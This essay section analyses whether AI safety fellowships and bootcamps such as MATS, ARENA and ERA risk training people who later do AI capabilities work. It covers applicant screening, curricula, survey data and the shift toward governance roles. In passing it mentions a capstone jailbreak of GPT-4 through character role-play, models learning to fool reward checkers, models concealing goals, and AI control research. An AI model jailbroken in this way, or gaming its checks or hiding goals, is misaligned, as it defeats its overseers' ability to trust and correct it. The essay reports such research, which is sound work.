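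Across three MATS cohorts, scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, predicted admission with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows' work. The correlation may be weak partly because most low scorers were not admitted, which left little variation in scores among the fellows. The MATS overview still recommends giving the test less weight. All the application data together explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts tested.

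Nobody has validated the risk-ordering score as a predictor of capabilities spillover. When the analysis appeared, the summer 2026 fellows had no mentor ratings or career outcomes yet. If 5% of the 126 fellows eventually do capabilities work, that is only six people, and MATS probably made only about a dozen offers to applicants in the lowest fifth. It would therefore take several cohorts, or some effort to follow rejected applicants too, to tell whether low scorers leave for capabilities work more often.

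MATS may already have dropped the question about ordering risks. Its description of the winter 2027 application doesn't mention that question, but lists two long written answers, two references, a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, and up to three questions for each track.

### Learned answers

A motivation test that scores answers against one fixed list is among the easiest to prepare for. An applicant who hears the preferred order from a friend in an earlier cohort can score near 100 without caring about anything on the list, and introductory safety courses teach much of it anyway. People who had applied to MATS before got further than first-time applicants, mainly because they cleared the early stages more often. They may have learned which answers the program wanted, or they may have become better researchers in the meantime. According to the overview, MATS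 would need to track their earlier applications to find out.

MATS also asked applicants to explain in writing why they had chosen their top three risks. It ran the explanations through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is AI-generated. Pangram flagged 21.8% of the 1,977 explanations it analyzed, according to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. Streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants with flagged explanations, or about 22 people, and 9.7% of those whose explanations Pangram classified as human-written.

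A flag doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The detector makes mistakes, especially with people who write English as a second language and use a chatbot to tidy up their prose. Committed applicants may also use a chatbot because they are lazy about forms. Applicants with flagged explanations had lower rubric scores on average, so reviewers may have rejected them because their applications were weak. The detector checks only the wording, so it can't catch someone who asks a chatbot how safety researchers rank the risks and then writes the paragraph unaided. MATS has had similar trouble with tests of skill. Its *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* notes that the test of research taste, meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running, had a "Cheated" label for people who misused AI tools.

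Feigning an interest in safety takes more work when the application is long. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* (2026), a fellow whom MATS accepted for autumn 2026 estimates that the process took 35 to 40 hours, more than half of which went into 14 answers for nine streams. The fellow had no machine learning or safety experience on their résumé, and joined a stream run by OpenAI's safety team. By this account, the opening essays dealt partly with how applicants think about AI safety. Applicants then completed a coding test, a test of research taste, research proposals, and a 25-minute interview that was mainly about research taste.

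Those hours would put off a casual applicant, but not someone who wants a research career at a frontier lab, since most of the work was research they would enjoy. The fellow also gave up a place on a master's course to take part, which is more convincing evidence of commitment than an essay. But the same choice would also have made sense for someone mainly interested in OpenAI.

### What mentors thought of their fellows' motives

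Mentors who work with a fellow for weeks have much more evidence of the fellow's motivation than anyone reading an application form. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that mentors gave fellows an average of 8.9 out of 10 for how "value aligned" they seemed, meaning how strongly good AI outcomes motivated them. A 10 meant that improving those outcomes was by far the fellow's main motivation, a 5 that the fellow "would potentially switch focus entirely if it became too personally inconvenient", and a 1 that the fellow was working on alignment by coincidence. MATS first left out the average to keep the report short, then added it after a reader questioned how the report presented another of the mentors' ratings.

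The next cohort's ratings look worse. In the discussion under the winter 2023–24 retrospective by Rocket and colleagues, a member of the MATS team gave a median of 8 and said that 85% of fellows had scored 6 or more, which the team member found very encouraging. Mentors therefore gave the other 15% a 5 or lower. If mentors rated all 63 fellows, that is about nine people who, by the wording of the scale, might drop safety if it became inconvenient, for example because a job elsewhere paid several times as much.

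A commenter objected that many of the mentors worked at frontier labs, which made them an odd choice to judge whether fellows wanted to join a lab for the prestige. The team member replied that mentors at labs gave an average rating of 7.3 and rated 78% of their fellows 6 or higher, while other mentors gave an average of 8.0 and rated 90% that high. This could mean that lab mentors were stricter or that their fellows were less committed. The team member suspected both, while the commenter thought the second explanation was much more likely.

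These averages can't show which explanation is right. MATS could learn more by having a mentor from a lab and one from elsewhere rate the same fellow. Regardless, 63% of fellows rated 5 or below had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of the rest. Anyone worried about spillover would look first at fellows with weak commitment and good contacts.

Mentors may also be unable to judge motivation separately from ability. According to the overview, the four ratings mentors give each fellow are correlated, and a single factor for overall quality explains 60% to 70% of the variation. If motivation is still one of the four, as it was in 2023, a fellow who does good experiments will tend to get a high mark for caring about AI risk as well. Motivation is also different from understanding the problem. In their research plans, the summer 2023 fellows lost the most marks on which threat their work addressed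 and how it would help, although some had put little effort into the plan because they didn't need one.

Programs can screen participants a second time, using what mentors have learned about them. In summer 2023, 33 fellows applied for the four-month extension and MATS accepted 25, based mainly on mentors' endorsements, research plans and outside funding. In the following cohort, one mentor took 30 people into a training phase and kept 10, based mainly on a two-week research project. Watching people work is surely better than reading their essays, but anyone rejected at that stage has already received much of the training.

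### How strict to be

MATS tells applicants that it wants people who are committed to its goals and "not just a general career in AI", and an internal memo argued for filtering on this more aggressively. One argument for a strict screen is that a fellow with the wrong motives may leave the program better at capabilities work, with a reference from a respected researcher. Another is that this fellow has taken someone else's place. The summer 2026 waitlist held 63 people whom at least one stream had wanted. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that taking an extra fellow would slow their own projects, so a poor choice sets back some safety research even if the fellow never does any capabilities work.

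MATS has leaned toward strictness for years. It wrote in 2023 that it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak one. Rocket and colleagues thought that some members of the summer 2023 cohort were unlikely to do alignment research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that MATS could have identified them with a better application. They then described a software engineering test as the remedy. Such a test may well have improved the research, but it doesn't distinguish a safety researcher from a future capabilities researcher.

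The benefit of a stricter screen depends on how well it predicts who will go on to capabilities work. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of technically qualified applicants would do so, and that a motivation score separates them from the others with an AUC of 0.65, similar to that of the risk-ordering score in predicting mentors' choices. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, rejecting the lower-scoring half of applicants cuts the share from 20% to about 13%. In a cohort of 126, that is 17 people instead of 25. The program would also reject 46% of the applicants who would have stayed in safety. MATS has eighteen applicants for every place, so it could perhaps accept that loss, though not in every stream. In summer 2023, one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met the mentor's standard. If the score predicts only mentors' preferences, rejecting half the applicants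 leaves the share at 20%.

Relying more heavily on the score would also make it a worse measure, because applicants would have more reason to learn the answers. Applicants who answer honestly and disagree would then lose out. Someone who has thought hard about AI risk and reached an unusual view of which dangers matter most scores lower than someone who has copied the standard view. Rewarding agreement with the field is odd for MATS, which in 2023 shared the worry about filling the field with overly deferential newcomers.

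Screening also loses undecided applicants. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done instead of the program, 41% included working at a technology company among their answers. One wrote, "I would be supporting ML capabilities research in a non-lead role." A cautious reviewer who read that on an application might well have rejected the applicant and missed a chance to prevent some capabilities work.

 

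MATS now asks applicants for its Residency, a separate program, what they would do if it did not offer them a place. The answer bears directly on *q*₀, the chance that someone would do capabilities work without the program, which a ranking of risks cannot reveal. It is still hard to act on, because an applicant who would otherwise join a product team at a frontier lab is both the biggest risk and the biggest opportunity, and because applicants will try to guess which answer the staff prefer. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows a similar question at the start of the program, when they already had places and so had less reason to guess. Their answers could show staff what sort of people their screening had been admitting.

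## Teaching general machine learning engineering

Much of the daily work in technical AI safety is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as loading a model, training it further, and working out why the results look wrong. Programs can teach these skills thoroughly and rely on participants to use them for safety, or they can concentrate on methods that mostly safety researchers need. Almost any AI company would like to hire someone who has taken a thorough engineering course. A narrower course is less useful to such companies, but it may also leave graduates unable to run an experiment by themselves.

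### MLAB

MLAB's organizers chose to teach general engineering. Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* offered to bring people interested in alignment up to date with modern machine learning engineering. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy. The organizers expected about 20 participants and got 28.

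According to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs. In the first week they rebuilt an image-recognition network layer by layer. They also wrote a simple copy of part of PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's parameters. In the second week they built two language models, BERT and GPT-2, from scratch. The third week covered how to split a large model's training across many chips, then reinforcement learning. All three weeks included exercises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A fourth, optional week was for projects and conversations with alignment researchers.

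Some participants were surprised to find so little about alignment in the main curriculum. Shlegeris answered that alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later. He also wrote, where prospective applicants could read it, that the ideal curriculum for machine learning work outside Redwood would be "not that different" from MLAB's.

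The course helped Redwood hire three of the 28 participants, and it made an offer to a fourth. About two thirds of the group were students who couldn't start work immediately, so Redwood made offers to perhaps four of the nine or so people it could have hired. An employer that trains people for its own safety team has less reason to worry about transferable skills, at least for the people it keeps.

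Redwood Research has no plans for a third MLAB, but other groups have reused the material. For example, *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* describes a version condensed into two weeks for just under ten people.

### ARENA's version

ARENA adopted much of this approach. *ARENA 2.0* (O'Rourke and McDougall) names MLAB as one of the main sources for the 2023 curriculum, along with Jacob Hilton's deep learning course. The 2023 program included four days on training at scale, which covered GPUs and how to split work between them. This was probably the part of the course closest to what a frontier lab does when it builds a new model. Participants gave the chapter a median rating of 5 out of 10 for its structure, and ARENA decided to move its most important parts into other chapters. The staff did this because the chapter wasn't very good, but breaking it up may also have reduced spillover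 a little.

In 2026, ARENA's program began with an optional week on neural networks, in which participants practiced PyTorch and backpropagation. Any company that trains models would value these skills, although it would expect most applicants to have them already.

In the next week, participants build and train a transformer and study interpretability. They look for circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a particular task, and train simple probes to read information out of the model. Knowing how to build a transformer is useful to any AI company, while finding circuits is useful mostly to safety researchers. However, someone who understands a model's internals may also be better at improving it.

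Reinforcement learning has the most obvious commercial value. Participants implement standard algorithms and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that Habryka blamed for making AI products easier to sell. ARENA teaches RLHF as the dominant alignment method. For its May–June 2026 round, ARENA added reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which developers reward a model for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. AI companies use this method to make models better at reasoning and coding. Safety researchers also need to understand it, because models trained this way sometimes learn to fool the checker.

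Part of the evaluations week is among the training least likely to aid capabilities work. Participants work out how an AI system might cause harm and design tests for it, and they now also study AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to get around its overseers. But they also build agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task, and a company that sells coding assistants needs the same skill. In the same round, participants' average confidence that they could design and build an agent rose from 4.5 to 8.3 out of 10.

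The value of the final week's capstone depends on the project. A well-made project is also evidence to employers that the applicant can finish something. According to O'Rourke and McDougall, recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic asked ARENA soon after the 2023 round whether any participants might suit them. ARENA took this as a sign that it was teaching skills these companies wanted, and a funder worried about spillover would draw the same conclusion.

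### How much skill a round adds

At the end of each round, ARENA asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the material equally well on their own. The table shows their average answers, in weeks, for three rounds. ARENA spent one week teaching each topic in all three rounds.

| Topic | Spring 2025 | January 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
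| Transformers and interpretability | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The January participants therefore thought that they had saved 9.4 − 4 = 5.4 weeks each. For all 29 of them, that comes to about 157 person-weeks, or roughly three person-years. (Six people skipped the optional week, which brings the total down to about 153.)

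Evaluations account for only 0.6 of the 5.4 weeks ARENA saved participants in January and 0.3 of the 5.6 weeks it saved them in the following round. Reinforcement learning accounts for 2.0 and 2.3 weeks. So ARENA seems to save participants the least time on evaluations, the week most specific to safety. If it dropped reinforcement learning to limit spillover, it would lose around 40% of the time it saves them.

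Only some of the three person-years saved could go to capabilities work. If 5% of the January participants took capabilities jobs, the time saved would add about eight weeks of capabilities work in total. A single participant who spends a year on safety instead of capabilities removes 52 weeks, as much time as the course saves nearly ten people combined. If ARENA's name or contacts get one person a year of capabilities work that they could not otherwise have had, that adds 52 weeks. By this estimate, faster learning matters much less than whether the course changes which jobs people want and can get.

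The estimate assumes that participants would have studied the material anyway. One participant in the May and June round said that ARENA's main benefit was the structure and motivation to study the material at all, not the speed. Another doubted that they would have learned even 10% of it alone. For people like these, the course adds several weeks' worth of learning beyond the time it saves, and may determine whether they get an engineering job.

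All these figures are guesses by participants who had enjoyed a month on the course and had not tried learning the material without it. ARENA measures progress mainly through surveys, so nobody knows how its graduates would score on a test compared with people who studied alone. Solo learners also vary widely. *ARENA learning experience* reports 42.7 hours of study on selected parts of the curriculum, including only 8.7 on the neural networks chapter, where the learner skipped an exercise that seemed too advanced to be necessary. People who can skip what they don't need may finish faster than the survey suggests, though they will also have learned less.

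The estimate also leaves out credentials and contacts. Since spring 2025, ARENA has given people who finish the course a certificate for their LinkedIn profile, where recruiters for both capabilities and safety teams can see it. When ARENA asked the January participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, 14 mentioned skills and 12 mentioned personal connections in AI safety. The connections are more likely than the skills to lead specifically to safety work, but some of the people participants meet work at frontier labs.

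### Free course materials

People whom ARENA has not interviewed and admitted can also take the course, because ARENA publishes its exercises and solutions for free. ARENA explains on its resources page that it had far more applicants than places and that the field needs "scalable ways of helping them to upskill". Redwood was more cautious and released the MLAB curriculum only to people who asked for it, which is a weak screen but gives Redwood a list of who has the material.

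ARENA's staff did think about the risk. After the 2023 round, O'Rourke and McDougall decided not to add teaching material on evaluations, adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) or scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) to the next one, except as options for replicating papers. They wanted more help from experts, and they thought good, widely available material on any of these topics might affect capabilities research for the worse, presumably by speeding it up. The decision is odd in hindsight, because the chapters on transformers and reinforcement learning, which have more obvious uses in capabilities work, were already online. ARENA has since made evaluations a full week of the course.

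By then the website had received more than 2,800 unique visitors, and over 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying the material. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) counted 1,223 stars and 777 forks for the code repository on 12 August 2026. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy, so neither number measures how many people did the exercises. Even if only 150 people a year each saved one week by using ARENA's exercises instead of something worse, together they would save about as much time as a whole in-person cohort. Nobody has asked the people using the exercises online why they want the skills.

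ARENA's public materials probably lead to little extra capabilities work, because anyone who wants to learn to build a language model can find many other free tutorials. ARENA adds a carefully tested set of exercises, with safety topics mixed in. Publishing them may draw a few engineers who came to learn about transformers into safety. The materials also help other safety programs. For instance, ML4Good, which runs bootcamps in several countries, asked to use parts of them.

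ARENA has a new learning site and intends to add user accounts and progress trackers. Accounts would let it ask independent learners about their jobs and career plans. The answers would be no more reliable than those on an application form, but ARENA could at least find out whether most of these learners are heading into AI safety work.

### Tying the skills to safety

A program can avoid teaching general skills by admitting people who already have them. In 2023, MATS said its mentors mostly chose highly capable people who already worked in AI or machine learning. These fellows gain less engineering skill from the program, so it adds less to what they could do in a capabilities job, although it still gives them references and contacts.

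Selecting for skill makes MATS look less exposed to spillover partly because its fellows learn engineering elsewhere. In 2023, participants in a MATS stream led by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used ARENA's materials extensively during their training phase, and 6 of the 15 named them among their three most helpful resources. ARENA alumni have also gone on to MATS, as ARENA mentions when it advertises for applicants.

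MATS's research plans also connect fellows' technical work with its purpose. One month into the in-person program, fellows had to write a plan that named a threat, explained how their project would reduce it (a "theory of change"), and listed planned outputs with deadlines. The plan could stop someone from doing a project that is interesting but has little to do with safety. It has much less influence on what fellows do after the program, when they may work for an employer who doesn't require one. Some fellows were also probably justifying projects they had already started, since they had spent a month with a mentor before writing the plan.

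Capstones work in a similar way, but they leave participants with something to show employers. In ARENA's 2023 round, everyone chose a project related to alignment, although ARENA did not strictly require it. One group automated a way to get GPT-4 and other chatbots to produce harmful text by having them play a character. Nearly half of the participants were still working on their projects when McDougall described the results. Someone with a published safety project can get a safety job more easily than someone who has only done exercises, which is a good reason to require a project. Still, only two of the January 2026 participants named the capstone as part of the most valuable thing they gained.

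The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, has used its courses to teach students to weigh how much a safety project would also advance capabilities. This can help researchers avoid advancing capabilities by mistake. For example, they might notice that a technique for making models follow instructions will also make those models easier to sell. The training is less useful to someone deciding whether to accept a job on a product team, who already knows that the job is capabilities work.

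None of these measures has been tested by comparing the careers of people who experienced them with those of similar people who did not. The closest evidence is ARENA's survey of its May and June 2026 cohort. Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 of the 26 said their career goals had changed at least partly, four of them significantly. They started out less confident than the January group and gained more, which is somewhat better evidence that a general course can draw people toward safety. But they answered on the last day, after five weeks among enthusiasts, and their answers don't show whether the capstone, the guest speakers or lunch with safety researchers made the difference.

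McDougall would probably credit the people participants meet. When a reader of *ARENA 2.0* remarked that ARENA had successfully trained a group of potential capabilities researchers, McDougall replied that people don't just acquire skills and then choose between safety and capabilities work. They also make friends in alignment and come to feel part of the field. He had quit his own job to work on alignment after attending the second MLAB. His experience fits the estimate above, in which one career change outweighs a good deal of faster learning, but he went on to found a safety program, so he may not be a typical alumnus.

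### Why safety teams want engineers

The main argument for teaching general skills is that safety organizations hire people who have them. O'Rourke and McDougall called hands-on engineering experience a massive bottleneck for newcomers to the field, and some of their participants had not learned about transformers at university. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator AI Safety Technical Program 2025* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA, expressly to help people improve at machine learning engineering so they could take technical roles in alignment.

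A course that avoided general engineering might not teach the safety material properly, because a researcher who can only call someone else's interpretability library will struggle when it returns a strange result. Some of ARENA's 2023 participants felt they had learned too little about RLHF and training at scale because the exercises relied on existing libraries that hid the important details. They wanted to build things from first principles, and ARENA planned to have later participants do more of that.

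Employers have since asked for more engineering. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side of AI safety. They still wanted candidates with the kind of deep technical training a bootcamp gives, but also wanted people who could navigate large production codebases and coordinate with other teams. Some suggested that programs give fellows access to shared computing clusters and large model codebases for practice. MATS's write-up synthesizes impressions from these conversations, so it doesn't establish how many employers would reject a candidate without these skills.

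This advice is hard to reconcile with limiting spillover. At frontier labs, the engineers who put safety methods into finished products have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. The labs fill many of these jobs with engineers they already employ, because the work takes years of industry experience. A program that prepared fellows for these jobs would give them almost exactly the training a capabilities team wants. One alumnus of ARENA's 2023 round, who saw a good chance of having to take a capabilities job for lack of safety funding, considered this basically unavoidable for any program that produces competent technical researchers. That seems right for people who build and train models, but less so for someone who designs evaluations and leaves most of the engineering to others.

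### When AI writes the code

AI coding tools are changing how valuable this training is. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This self-reported figure doesn't measure who decided what to build or who noticed problems. But an engineer whose main strength is writing model-training code quickly has less to offer such a company than in 2022, when MLAB began.

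The people MATS interviewed expected organizations to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. They also said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted poor code that someone later had to rewrite. If that is right, fewer people will be able to get capabilities jobs with only a few weeks of training. The same will be true of safety jobs, since MATS interviewed people at safety nonprofits as well as labs. The net effect depends heavily on which kind of job disappears faster, and the interviews do not settle that.

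Building a model by hand may still be useful training even if nobody does it at work, because people who have done it are better at recognizing bad code. Safety and capabilities employers both need that judgment, and both need research taste, which MATS's interviewees described as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Someone who can tell which experiments are worth running would be valuable to a capabilities team too, possibly more so once AI agents can run the experiments. Replacing engineering exercises with lessons in research judgment would therefore not remove the spillover problem, and might make each person who leaves for capabilities work more useful there.

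Judgment about safety problems should transfer less to capabilities work. ARENA's new chapter on alignment science contains five sets of exercises, each meant to take a day or two, on subjects such as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more generally. These exercises are probably ARENA's best chance to teach something current that a capabilities employer would value less. But one of the most frequent requests from the May and June participants was for more on working with coding agents, which is about as general a skill as ARENA could teach.

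AI assistants could also make independent study faster, which would reduce the time a course saves. Over three successive rounds, ARENA participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn transformers and interpretability on their own fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4. But the estimated total for the whole course has barely changed since spring 2025, because the latest participants gave longer estimates for neural networks and reinforcement learning. Many of them were academics from other fields, which may explain the difference better than any change in the AI tools.

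## The shift toward governance and evaluation roles

Programs can also limit spillover by preparing people for jobs that don't involve building models. People in AI governance work on the laws, standards and company policies that constrain how companies develop and use AI. People in technical governance build the tools these rules depend on, such as ways to check how much computing power a developer has used. Evaluators test models that other people have built. Fellowships have added places in these areas since 2024, but the shift is smaller than it appears from the new track names, and neither MATS nor the other fellowships discussed below give spillover as a reason for it.

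### MATS since 2024

MATS began as a technical program, and in winter 2023–24 interpretability accounted for 44% of its fellows' research. Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share and support governance mentors. They expected at least two technical governance mentors in summer 2024, and within days of publication MATS had four governance mentors. The table shows how the mix of research changed over the following year. The summer 2024 figures are what MATS staff intended, and the last column comes from MATS's account of its winter 2024–25 cohort.

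| Research area | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 (planned) | Winter 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 44% | 35% | 23% |
| Oversight and control | 17% | 27% | 31% |
| Evaluations | 18% | 17% | 22% |
| Governance | not given | not given | 10% |

Interpretability's share fell by 21 percentage points in a year, while oversight and control rose by 14 points and evaluations by only 4. Governance had 8 of the 77 fellows. The categories are coarse, but most of the shift was from one kind of technical research to another.

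By summer 2026 MATS had five tracks. It has published how many people who ticked each track on the application form got an offer.

| Track ticked | Applied | Reached final stage | Offered a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 |

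Applicants could tick several tracks, so the last column does not show how many places each track had, and it adds up to far more than the 126 offers MATS made. Governance had at most roughly 37 places, or 29%, assuming nobody ticked both governance tracks and everyone who ticked one joined a governance stream. The true share is probably much lower, since only 19 offers went to people who had not ticked the empirical track. People interested in policy and strategy reached the final stage more often than empirical applicants (45% against 38%) but received offers less often (4% against 6%).

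The tracks changed again for the autumn. MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven: empirical; theory; strategy and forecasting; policy and governance; systems security; biosecurity; and founding and field-building. The biosecurity track and the founding and field-building track are new. Some biosecurity fellows will study how to stockpile protective equipment or compare ways of responding to a pandemic, work that is far removed from training language models.

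In winter 2024–25, MATS had a separate evaluations track with 17 fellows. Its analysis of the summer 2026 cohort puts the streams that test models for dangerous capabilities under the empirical track, so anyone who relies on track names will miss the fellows working on evaluations.

### How MATS chooses mentors

The mix of research areas depends mainly on which mentors MATS accepts, because each mentor brings their own. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, who hosts the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that in 2022 he chose mentors whose writing had impressed him or who were around the Lightcone offices. As MATS grew from about 30 fellows toward 60, he came to see this as an arbitrary way to steer a whole field.

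MATS now relies on outside advisers to help choose its mentors. For winter 2024–25, according to MATS, 87 people applied to be mentors and together wanted 223 fellows, but there was room for only 80. MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30. Twelve took part, from safety nonprofits, lab safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. They rated applicants out of ten, mostly in their own fields, and suggested how many fellows each applicant should have. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also accepted some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly in case the advisers shared a bias.

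Mentor applicants' chances differed a lot by field. At MATS, 11 of 18 applicants in oversight and control became mentors, as did 8 of 14 in evaluations, 6 of 15 in governance, and 7 of 24 in interpretability. MATS aimed to judge the quality of research directions, draw on a range of perspectives, and find good mentors. These aims did not include assessing whether people trained in a field tend to leave for capabilities work, though an adviser who worried about that could have given a lower rating.

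One reader complained that totals by field gave outsiders little basis for checking the advisers' judgment. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers, including Shlegeris of Redwood and Nanda of Google DeepMind.

The process has since grown. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor in summer 2026 and about 30 advisers reviewed them. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth and rejected the bottom 40%. For those in between it used returning mentors' past ratings and a list of research agendas it wanted to encourage. (He also said that MATS rejected about 80%, which would leave 55 mentors, not the 100 that MATS advertised. Perhaps the larger number includes co-mentors who did not apply separately.)

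### ERA, SPAR and other fellowships

ERA, which runs a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, has leaned toward governance for longer than MATS. In 2024, a commenter who works in AI policy cited ERA as an example for MATS to follow, reporting that two thirds of its fellows would work on governance or technical governance. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists nine people in governance, eight in technical governance and seven in technical safety, so the share has hardly changed, at 17 of 24 (71%).

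ERA's labels are loose too. Its technical governance group includes someone testing how well models conceal a goal, which would count as an evaluation elsewhere, and someone writing recommendations on UK labor policy. But ERA puts "measuring and eliciting dangerous capabilities" under its technical track.

SPAR, a part-time remote program that pairs beginners with mentors for three months, said in 2025 that it had substantially increased its share of policy projects, to over 30 of more than 80. By spring 2026, it offered about 45 policy and governance projects out of more than 130. The number of these projects rose by about half in one round, but their share stayed a little over a third.

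Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offered four research areas, two of them in governance, but did not say how many fellows each would have. The labs' own training has not shifted toward governance in the same way. Anthropic says more than 200 people have joined its fellows program since early 2025, and the research areas it lists, such as interpretability, security and AI control, are all technical. Any estimate of the field's overall mix would have to account for the size of each program, since ERA takes only two dozen fellows a round.

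### Why the programs did it

MATS initially struggled to recruit governance mentors. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. For the two cohorts after winter 2023–24, it approached 25 and heard back from seven more. A member of the team wrote in 2024 that MATS was limited by the supply of mentors rather than by money. Other fellowships were already using most of the available people, and some governance researchers might not want to be associated with alignment or the Berkeley scene around it. The shortage seems to have eased quickly, since 15 prospective governance mentors applied for what turned out to be six places in winter 2024–25.

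Rocket and colleagues explained MATS's interest in governance fellows by citing a growing consensus that governance could help reduce existential risk, and they thought technical governance was a natural fit for the program. Employer demand came up later, in interviews MATS held at the end of 2025. People hiring for governance jobs wanted candidates with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. The interviewees suggested placing fellows in congressional offices, think tanks and agencies. MATS spoke to few governance employers and had already been taking governance fellows for over a year, so the interviews can explain an expansion but not the original decision.

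Recent advertisements fit that demand. For winter 2027, MATS invites policy professionals, particularly those with backgrounds in fields like national security, US–China relations and nuclear policy. All fellows get $6,400 a month, but those in non-technical tracks get at most $8,000 a month for computing, half the limit for technical tracks. Governance fellows cost less as a result, though MATS has not said that this is why it takes them.

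Funders' influence is harder to determine. Kidd told Haimes that he had modeled the committee of advisers on the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted about its own grants. He said that Coefficient Giving had discussed research directions with MATS in the early days but had not taken part in choosing mentors for at least two and a half years. Other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy, were more selective because they looked for gaps to fill. He didn't say that any of them had asked for governance work, but even so, a committee modeled on a funder's advisers will probably share the funder's preferences.

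The nearest thing to a spillover argument came from outside the programs. The commenter who praised ERA noted that MATS fellows most wanted to hear from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI at a career fair, and asked whether training people for those companies was the best use of the program. His main point was that the labs could attract and pay talented people more easily than governments. This argument concerns where recruits are most needed, and it would hold even if no MATS fellow ever did capabilities work. The MATS team member responded by describing the search for mentors. SPAR gave no reason for adding policy projects, and ERA says its governance research helps institutions understand and control fast-changing risks. So funders shouldn't credit these programs with adopting governance tracks to guard against spillover, although the tracks may reduce it anyway.

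### Policy skills and company lobbying

Knowing how to design an incident-reporting rule is of little use to a team that trains models. ERA's governance fellows include a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office, a lawyer who has worked in criminal prosecution, and someone who spent nearly a decade at the United Nations Development Programme. Most of them would probably never have done capabilities research, even without ERA.

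For such fellows, *q*₀ and *q*₁ in the formula from the first section are both close to zero. They create almost no spillover, but the program also has almost no capabilities work to prevent. Suppose a program gives ten places to lawyers instead of people like the undecided group in the invented example, where training removed 16 units of capabilities work per 100 people. The program's gross capabilities share falls, which looks good in a report to funders, but the program forgoes a reduction of 1.6 units of capabilities work.

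However, AI companies do hire policy people. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, says in *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* that its alumni have gone to governments, think tanks and universities, and also to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It doesn't say what they do at those companies, where a policy job could involve writing safety commitments or persuading legislators to weaken a bill.

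Employers told MATS they want people who understand political timing, can build relationships across party lines and know how a bureaucracy works. Lobbying teams want the same skills. A few months in a congressional office would make a fellow more valuable to a regulator, but also to a company that would rather not be regulated.

The usual count of alumni in capabilities work also omits lobbyists, because they do neither research nor engineering. A program could therefore truthfully report that none of its policy alumni do capabilities work while several help AI companies avoid regulation. If one of them delays a testing requirement by a year, that could easily do more harm than one extra engineer on a large team. Policy training causes very little spillover if only research and engineering count, but under a broader definition the amount depends on whether graduates support regulation or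 help companies avoid it.

### Evaluation skills and benchmarks

Evaluation is closer to capabilities work than governance is. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an evaluator gives it suitable tools, tries different instructions, allows many attempts and perhaps trains it further on similar tasks, because a half-hearted test would make a dangerous model look safe. This is called elicitation, and people who turn models into products do much the same. Someone good at elicitation would still be useful to a product team, even though the team also has to make the ability cheap and reliable, while an evaluator only has to establish that it exists.

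Evaluation streams do not seem to attract less technical people either. In its analysis of summer 2026 selection, MATS found that streams testing dangerous capabilities weighted the technical scores roughly evenly, while good soft skills counted slightly against applicants, if at all. MATS also heard that expertise in evaluating language models can help outsiders get considered for safety research at frontier labs, so evaluation can be a way into the labs as well as a career outside them.

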